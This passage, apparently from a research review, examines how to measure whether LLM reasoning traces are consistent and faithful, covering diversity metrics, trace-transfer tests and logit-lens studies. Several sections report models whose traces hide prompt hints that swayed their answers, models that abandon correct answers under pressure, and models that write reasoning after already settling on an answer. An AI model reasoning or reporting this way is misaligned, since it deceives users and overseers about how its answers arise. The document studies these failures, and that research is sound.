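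| Approaches compared | The two sets | Scores from a perfect metric | Difference | Problems used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | WWWW, WWXX | 0 and 0.67 | 0.67 | 102, 178, 130 |
| 2 and 3 | WWXX, WWXY | 0.67 and 0.83 | 0.17 | 92, 112, 96 |
| 3 and 4 | WWXY, WXYZ | 0.83 and 1 | 0.17 | 57, 58, 60 |

Going from one approach to two changes the perfect score four times as much as adding a third or fourth. A real metric responds to wording and layout too, and random variation in these can easily hide a difference of 0.17. The harder comparisons also use far fewer than 469 problems, though each problem contributed 500 pairs of sets.

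Lee and colleagues tested single pairs to check whether averaging caused the problem. They drew one pair of solutions with the same approach and one pair with different approaches, and counted how often a metric gave the different-approach pair the larger distance. The metrics did about as well as they had when comparing one approach with two. Lee and colleagues conclude that the distances themselves cause the problem. That is probably right for the mistakes on single pairs, but the table suggests that averaging makes the metrics do worse on the harder comparisons.

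Surprisingly, cosine distance was the weakest of the three metrics in the single-pair test for all three models, and bigram distance, which is based on counts of two-word sequences, was the strongest for two of them. RPD did not beat bigram distance, even though it had outperformed full-text distances in the easier test by Ju and colleagues.

This test scores every metric against GPT-5.2's groups. The human check described earlier found that GPT-5.2's judgments were reliable on clear pairs but no better than chance on disputed ones. If GPT-5.2 split one approach into two groups, a metric that correctly treated them as alike would lose credit. This may affect the harder comparisons more, since finding three or four groups requires finer distinctions. The metrics' poor results there therefore partly reflect disagreement with GPT-5.2, though nobody has measured by how much.

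These metrics can still help determine whether a model solves a problem in much the same way every time or uses more than one approach. But when two models both use several approaches, the metrics are a poor basis for judging which is more consistent.

### Training that preserves one kind of variety

Reinforcement learning for correct answers tends to make a model's solutions more alike. Some training methods try to prevent this by also rewarding diversity, as measured by some metric. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a standard algorithm that rewarded only correctness in this experiment, and with three methods that also reward diversity. DQO rewards solutions whose embeddings are spread out, DIVER-TD rewards solutions that share little wording, and DIVER-ED rewards equations that appear in no other solution.

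To see what happened to the approaches, the researchers drew up to 64 correct solutions per problem and had GPT-5.2 group them. They then calculated how many groups a random 16 of these solutions would cover on average. With M correct solutions and nᵢ of them in group i:

expected approaches = Σ [1 − (M − nᵢ choose 16) / (M choose 16)]

The fraction is the chance that all 16 solutions come from outside group i. For example, if 60 of 64 solutions share one approach and the other 4 share another, a random sample of 16 will include the rarer approach about 69% of the time, so the expected number of approaches in the sample is 1.69. Among all pairs of the 64 solutions, 88% share an approach. A researcher could therefore accurately report either that the model uses nearly two approaches or that it is 88% consistent.

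These are the results for 16 correct solutions, averaged over problems. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of three training runs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, one run | Qwen2.5-3B, one run | Qwen2.5-3B, three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.956 | 2.302 | – |
| GRPO | 1.761 | 1.786 | 1.707 ± 0.091 |
| DQO | 1.508 | 1.853 | 1.690 ± 0.141 |
| DIVER-TD | 1.524 | 1.519 | 1.613 ± 0.088 |
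| DIVER-ED | 1.573 | 1.884 | 1.753 ± 0.124 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the untrained one. On the 7B model, the three methods that reward diversity also left fewer approaches than GRPO did. On the 3B model, DQO and DIVER-ED came out slightly above GRPO and DIVER-TD clearly below it in the single run, but over three runs the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. There is therefore strong evidence that these methods failed to preserve the original range of approaches, but the evidence that they narrow it more than ordinary training comes from only one run per method on one model.

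Both DIVER methods nevertheless preserved the diversity they were rewarding. Lee and colleagues explain how this can happen by splitting the average textual distance into two parts:

average distance = α × (distance within an approach) + (1 − α) × (distance between approaches)

Here α is the share of pairs that use the same approach. If α is 0.6 and the distance is 0.30 within an approach and 0.50 between approaches, the average distance is 0.38. If training then raises α to 0.7 and the distance within an approach to 0.45, the average rises to 0.465 even though more pairs share an approach. In the real training runs, 80.6% of DIVER-TD's gain in textual diversity between steps 25 and 100 came from greater variation among solutions with the same approach. Under DIVER-ED, equations also became more varied mainly within approaches.

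A researcher who measured wording would therefore conclude that training had kept the model's solutions varied, while one who measured approaches would conclude that they had become more alike. The approach count again depends on GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet 5 confirmed the drop in approaches for the 3B model. The researchers counted approaches only on problems where every version of the 3B model had produced at least 16 correct solutions, so the results may not hold for harder problems.

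### A case where four measures agree

The choice of metric matters less in a study of political judgments. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations each score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, twice a day for 30 days. The configurations were Gemini, Mistral, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. They explained each score in a comment of at most 100 characters, with a median length of 11 words.

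Vasilyev treated comparing reasons as a search task. He averaged the 30 comments one chatbot made on an item in one daily run, then ranked all of another chatbot's comments from the other run by similarity to that average. If the two chatbots give similar reasons, the comments about the same item should rank first. The score, mean average precision, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.025 for a random ranking of the comments on presidential actions.

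He repeated this with one measure based on word frequencies and three based on different encoders. The measures matched comments from the same chatbot with an average precision of 0.92 to 0.95, and matched different chatbots' comments on presidential actions with 0.80 to 0.84. They also gave similar rankings of which chatbots were most alike, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. Under every measure, the two Opus settings were nearly interchangeable.

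Brevity may help explain this agreement, since an 11-word comment has no room for the restated problem, calculation or final check that distort metric scores on mathematical solutions. But it can't be the only reason, because the explanations in the study by Zuo and colleagues averaged only 14 to 22 words, and word-based and embedding-based metrics still gave opposite results.

The search task is also easier than comparing reasons. Suppose one chatbot writes "The rail link cut travel times and pollution" and another writes "The rail link ran over budget and drew few riders." Both comments are clearly about the rail link, so they would score well even though their reasons have nothing in common. Vasilyev acknowledges that topic words explain part of the success. Four measures that all detect topic could agree closely without any of them measuring whether the reasons match.

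The comparison also involved large differences between configurations. Some were the same model at different settings, but others came from different companies. Each score averages over many comments, and most measures can detect large differences between such averages. Averaging alone isn't enough, however, since the Romanian study averaged 75 outputs per model and its measures still disagreed. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could ask for reasons of 10, 50 and 200 words on the same items and check whether the measures agree less as the reasons get longer, which none of these studies did.

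Whether chatbots recognised one another's comments on reforms as well as those on presidential actions depends on the measure. With word frequencies, average precision was 0.80 for both. With embeddings, it was lower for reforms than for presidential actions, at 0.74 to 0.77. Vasilyev suggests that chatbots discuss most reforms in similar terms, such as growth and long-run costs, so the comments' embeddings lie close together, but the reforms can still be distinguished by a few specific words.

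### A comparison without a scale

Andersson and Wang (2026) collected 240 explanations for their master's thesis, *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each explained 20 pieces of Python code and the classification of 20 software requirements, once with a short prompt and once with a detailed one. All three models ran at temperature 0, so the compared pairs come from different models answering the same prompt.

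Cosine similarities ranged from 0.609 to 0.948. Andersson and Wang note that no fixed threshold separates high scores from low ones, and they interpret each score relative to this range. This allows comparisons between conditions. For example, the detailed prompt raised the average from 0.888 to 0.905 for code but lowered it from 0.894 to 0.850 for requirements. Andersson and Wang also conclude more broadly that the explanations are often close in meaning, but the scores aren't enough to support this because they don't report the encoder's similarity scores for explanations of unrelated code.

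A threshold would have made the result look more definite than it was. The study has 12 average scores, one for each pair of models under each combination of task and prompt. Of these, 11 would count as similar with a threshold of 0.85, but only three with a threshold of 0.90.

Andersson and Wang also had people and Claude Opus 4.7 judge 12 pairs of explanations, and found that the people and the model didn't always agree. They chose pairs with low cosine similarity so that participants would have differences to notice. This makes sense for comparing quality, but it means they didn't test whether explanations with high similarity, such as a cosine of 0.94, can give different reasons.

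### What a consistency report should state

A consistency score is hard to interpret without a definition of "the same explanation." The DIVER results could count as either more or less consistent, depending on whether the definition refers to approach or wording. The definition should also say whether two traces must reach the same conclusion, since similar traces can end in different verdicts, as in flip pairs. In one example from *Same Text, Different Numbers*, two models pointed to the same feature of a text but disagreed about whether it amounted to political risk.

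Readers also need to know where the pairs came from. Consistency can be measured between two samples from one prompt, two models given the same prompt, or two items in one list, but only the first shows what would happen if a user asked again. The model version also matters. Midway through Vasilyev's month, Mistral changed the system behind its chatbot, and the average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 to 90 characters. A pair with one comment from before the change and one from after it compares two different systems.

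Reported consistency can also depend on the choice of questions. Lee and colleagues found at least three workable approaches for 0.7% of the problems in GSM8K (a set of school-level word problems), 33% in MATH and 49% in OlympiadBench. A model might therefore look highly consistent in its approach on GSM8K only because the problems allow few alternatives.

The report should name the encoder or judge and give its settings, which for a judge include the full prompt and the form of the answer. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, but a study that counted ratings of 3 and above as matches would record a match, while one that asked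 for yes or no would not.

Reporting a floor and a ceiling for a consistency score lets readers interpret its level. For a yes-or-no judge, the equivalent is to report its error rates on pairs known to match and on pairs known to differ. Readers can use these rates to correct the judge's verdicts, as described in the section on language-model judges. A paper that uses a threshold should justify it and test nearby values.

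Those error rates have to come from people reading traces similar in length, subject and source to the ones in the study. Lee and colleagues checked their judge on solutions from untrained base models, then applied it to models whose training had changed how they wrote. The checked pairs should also span the whole range of scores, including pairs the metric scores as nearly identical. A small check leaves a wide margin of error. If the metric matches the readers' judgments on 45 of 50 randomly chosen pairs, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 79% to 96%.

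## What does agreement between traces show about how the answer was reached?

Suppose a metric does well on all the checks just described and finds that ten traces for one question give the same explanation. Because the metric compares only text, this finding doesn't establish that the model reached its answer in the same way ten times, or that the traces describe how it did so. Both are claims about the model's computation, meaning the numerical operations that produce each token.

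### From text to computation

If one model writes exactly the same text twice from the same prompt, it has done essentially the same computation both times, because its internal values depend only on the tokens so far and the only random step is picking the next token. But the text may still describe that computation inaccurately, however many times the model repeats it.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises a well-known demonstration of this problem. When researchers added text to a prompt to suggest a particular answer, the models' answers shifted, but their reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Ten samples from such a prompt could all give the same plausible argument for the suggested answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, also describes models changing their answers when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question.

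*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't list everything that affected a decision. This is a fair defence of the trace, but it doesn't make agreement between traces better evidence of how the answer was reached, because two traces can match in every claim and both leave out what decided the answer.

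Differences between traces are just as ambiguous. A model might have memorised the answer to the handshake puzzle and then write either Trace A or Trace C to support it, or it might actually use two different ways of counting. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite evidence, mostly from smaller models, that a model can reach one conclusion by several internal routes. They also point out that models compute in parallel but write in sequence, so one computation may have more than one reasonable description.

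An unreliable metric can also produce a difference by itself. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three automatic classifiers judged how often traces were faithful in the same 10,276 cases. Their results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on one type of case two classifiers agreed with a kappa of only 0.06. Someone who scored two models with different classifiers could report a gap that came entirely from the classifiers.

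| Metric's result | Possible explanations |
| --- | --- |
| The traces match | one computation, described accurately; one computation with the same inaccurate account; different computations with one standard account; a difference that the metric missed |
| The traces differ | different computations; one computation described in two ways; a metric that reacted to wording |

A trace can support a different answer from the one the model gives, so, as with flip pairs, much the same reasoning can come with different answers. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put models under pressure to abandon correct answers. When an answer first changed, the trace still supported the correct one in 50% to 55% of cases on three data sets. The rate was 32% on arithmetic word problems, where the answer is usually the last step of the calculation.

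### Comparing traces by their effect

A researcher can give each trace to a model and compare the answers it produces, instead of comparing what the traces contain. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) evaluates traces this way, by their effect on another model. The comparison needs no encoder or judge if a script can check the answers.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether one model's trace leads other models to the same answer. Five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters answered questions under four conditions:

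- *Empty*: the space for reasoning contained nothing.
- *Default*: the model used its own trace.
- *Transfer*: the model received another model's trace instead.
- *Ensembled*: the model received a trace built from several models' suggestions. At each point, a separate model added the suggestion it found most predictable.

A trace that contains the answer would make this test trivial, so another language model removed sentences that stated the final answer.

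On 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which ask for a clinical value based on a patient's notes, agreement between models rose from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66%. On Instruction Induction, where a model works out a rule from five examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62% with ensembled traces. Agreement on the second benchmark was measured by textual similarity rather than exact matches, so the sizes of the two increases aren't comparable.

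Much of the agreement on MedCalc-Bench was on wrong answers. Average accuracy was at most 41% under any condition, and pairs of models can't agree on the right answer more often than the models are right on average. So when pairs agreed on 66% of questions, they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 25%. Traces could also mislead a stronger model. GPT-OSS-20B was right 45% of the time with no trace, but only 24% with traces from the smallest model.

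The researchers chose which trace each model received, so this is good evidence that the text affects the answer. Pal and colleagues also compared each model's answers with and without random sampling, which matched only 20% to about 50% of the time. Two models sharing a trace could therefore agree more often than one model writing two traces. This suggests that much of the variation in answers arises while a model is writing its trace, not afterwards.

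### Why the same answer is weaker than the same explanation

If we deleted the last calculation from Traces A and C, a model could still finish either one and answer 15, so the two would have the same effect despite using different approaches. The sentence "There are 15 handshakes" would have that effect too. Comparing traces by effect can therefore put all correct derivations in one group, which is the same weakness that mutual entailment has.

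A capable model would also answer 15 without any trace. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) separates several reasons why a transferred trace may appear to work: it may contain the answer, it may help the receiving model continue, or the receiving model may be able to solve the problem without it. The result also depends on which model receives the trace, since *CoT-X* (2025) found that traces transfer better between models of the same family.

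Revealing the trace gradually makes the test more informative. *Reasoning that Travels* does this and, in one version, forces the receiving model to answer at each point. After "Six times five is 30", a weak model might answer 30. After the third arrival in Trace C, it might answer 3. The traces would then lead the model to different intermediate answers, even though they end at the same final answer.

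The test also needs suitable controls. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced traces with others of similar length written for different questions, and the probability of the original answer fell on average for every model. This shows that the text matters, but swapping in a different explanation for the same question would be a harder and more relevant test. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change a model's behaviour. Compared with neutral filler, the reasoning itself had only a modest effect.

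Some tests of how a sentence affects the answer still depend on a similarity metric. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures a sentence's importance by cutting a trace just before it, generating new continuations and comparing the final answers. It counts a replacement sentence as different only if its cosine similarity to the original is below the median for the paper's data. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses the same kind of cut-off. But a replacement that negates the original can have a very high cosine similarity, so the method would exclude it even though its effect on the answer would be especially informative.

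### Does equal content have an equal effect?

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (ICML 2026) tested whether traces with the same content but different lengths lead to equally accurate answers. It defines content as the facts, operations and intermediate values in a trace, arranged in a directed acyclic graph, where arrows run from each value to the results that depend on it and never form a loop. Traces A and B have the same graph, in which 6 and 5 lead to 30, and 30 and 2 lead to 15. Trace C has a different graph because it adds the numbers from 0 to 5.

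Language models rewrote traces for eight benchmarks in a concise and a verbose style. The researchers had two equivalence checks, an algorithm based partly on the graphs and a language-model judge, and kept rewrites that passed a check. They then replaced the numbers with placeholders and had one of four models complete the phrase "The answer is".

The verbose versions usually raised accuracy, typically by 1 to 4 percentage points. The paper reports an increase in 25 of 32 combinations of benchmark and model, but that includes any that rose under at least one check. Under the judge alone, accuracy rose in 20. Some effects were much larger. The verbose versions lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 20.6 points on a coin-flip task and raised OLMo-2-7B's by 27.6 points on a letter-joining task.

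Equal content therefore often had a similar effect, but not always, and it is uncertain whether the content was really equal. On a set of school-level word problems, the algorithm accepted 28.8% of the concise rewrites by a shared model but only 12.9% of the verbose ones, while the judge tended to accept more of the verbose ones. Among rewrites that passed both checks, the effects were typically about half as large. The algorithm couldn't check the coin and letter tasks, which had the largest effects, so those results rely on the judge alone. A second language model checked the judge's verdicts on 5,562 rewrites of the word problems and agreed with 88.3% of them (kappa 0.586).

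In another part of the study, the researchers drew repeated samples from 25 models and paired shorter and longer traces that followed the same plan for the same question. For models that had learned to reason through their own training, the extra length made almost no difference to accuracy. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs were about 2 points more accurate with the longer traces. Where longer traces did better, the extra text tended to contain checks of the result. Two traces can therefore share a plan but differ in content that affects the answer.

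Traces can also affect an answer without giving a reason for it. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* reports in its conference abstract that, in a test with quiz questions, naming a person or thing in the trace raised the log-probability of that name as an answer by 12 to 17. An increase of 12 multiplies a very unlikely name's probability by about 160,000. Two traces could therefore lead to the same answer because they mention the same name, even if their arguments have nothing in common.

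### When does the model settle on its answer?

A model may write out reasoning towards an answer it has already reached internally. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* by comparing traces with the model's activations, the internal values it computes while writing.

They used the *logit lens*, which converts activations from inside the model into probabilities for the next token. At each step of a trace, they recorded two things:

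- The model counted as committed if the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3.
- The text counted as having reached the answer if the correct answer had already appeared in it.

A step matched if both were true or neither was. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, an average of 61.9% of steps matched. The rate ranged from 4.4% for one model on a graph-planning task to 91.6% for another on academic questions. In one graph-planning problem, the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, but the model wrote more than 30 further steps.

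In 58.0% of the mismatches the study classified, the probability hardly changed from one step to the next. Li and colleagues call these *confabulated steps* and interpret most of them as text written after the answer was settled. Their definition would also include a step where the answer had appeared in the text but the lens still gave it a low probability. In a smaller check of 314 problems, however, the model's committed answer never changed during confabulated steps.

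Replacing a confabulated step with text from another trace lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing a nearby step lowered it by 2.0. On a logical deduction task, accuracy was 8.0 points higher after cutting the trace at a confabulated step than after cutting it at a nearby one, but there was no difference on competition mathematics. Some of these steps therefore appear unnecessary, though they may still matter on harder problems.

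Comparing the texts couldn't reveal any of this. Two samples might both give Trace A's argument in slightly different words, but the lens might detect 15 at the first sentence of one and only after the division in the other. A good text metric would correctly rate them as equivalent. When language models judged the type of mismatch from the text and some summary information, their labels matched the activation-based labels only 24% of the time, partly because they labelled whole traces while the detectors labelled steps.

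The measure of commitment is a proxy, so the 61.9% is not the share of reasoning steps that are faithful. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so a model that is confidently wrong throughout can match at every step. It can also miss the point at which a model has effectively solved the problem. In one trace, the model derived a lower bound of 16 while the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 only at the next step, where the model stated that the minimum was 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

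### Which conclusions need more than a text comparison?

A validated equivalence score supports conclusions only about the text of the explanations. Researchers need interventions to establish what caused an answer, and they usually also need activations to draw conclusions about the model's internal processes.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| A user who asks again will probably get the same explanation | equivalence scores for independent samples from that prompt |
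| One model explains itself more consistently than another | the same scores, with similar error rates for both models |
| A hint in the prompt affected the answer | answers with and without the hint |
| The answer depends on what the trace contains | edited or swapped traces, with controls for format and length |
| The model settled on its answer before writing the reasoning | activations, preferably with interventions on them |
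| Two differently worded traces came from the same internal process | activations from both runs, and interventions to find which parts matter |

Even when an intervention on the text shows that the answer depends on the trace, the trace can omit part of the relevant computation, as *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how a model's internal states and its visible text develop over the course of a trace. To compare two runs in this way, a researcher would still have to decide how much their internal states could differ and still count as the same process.
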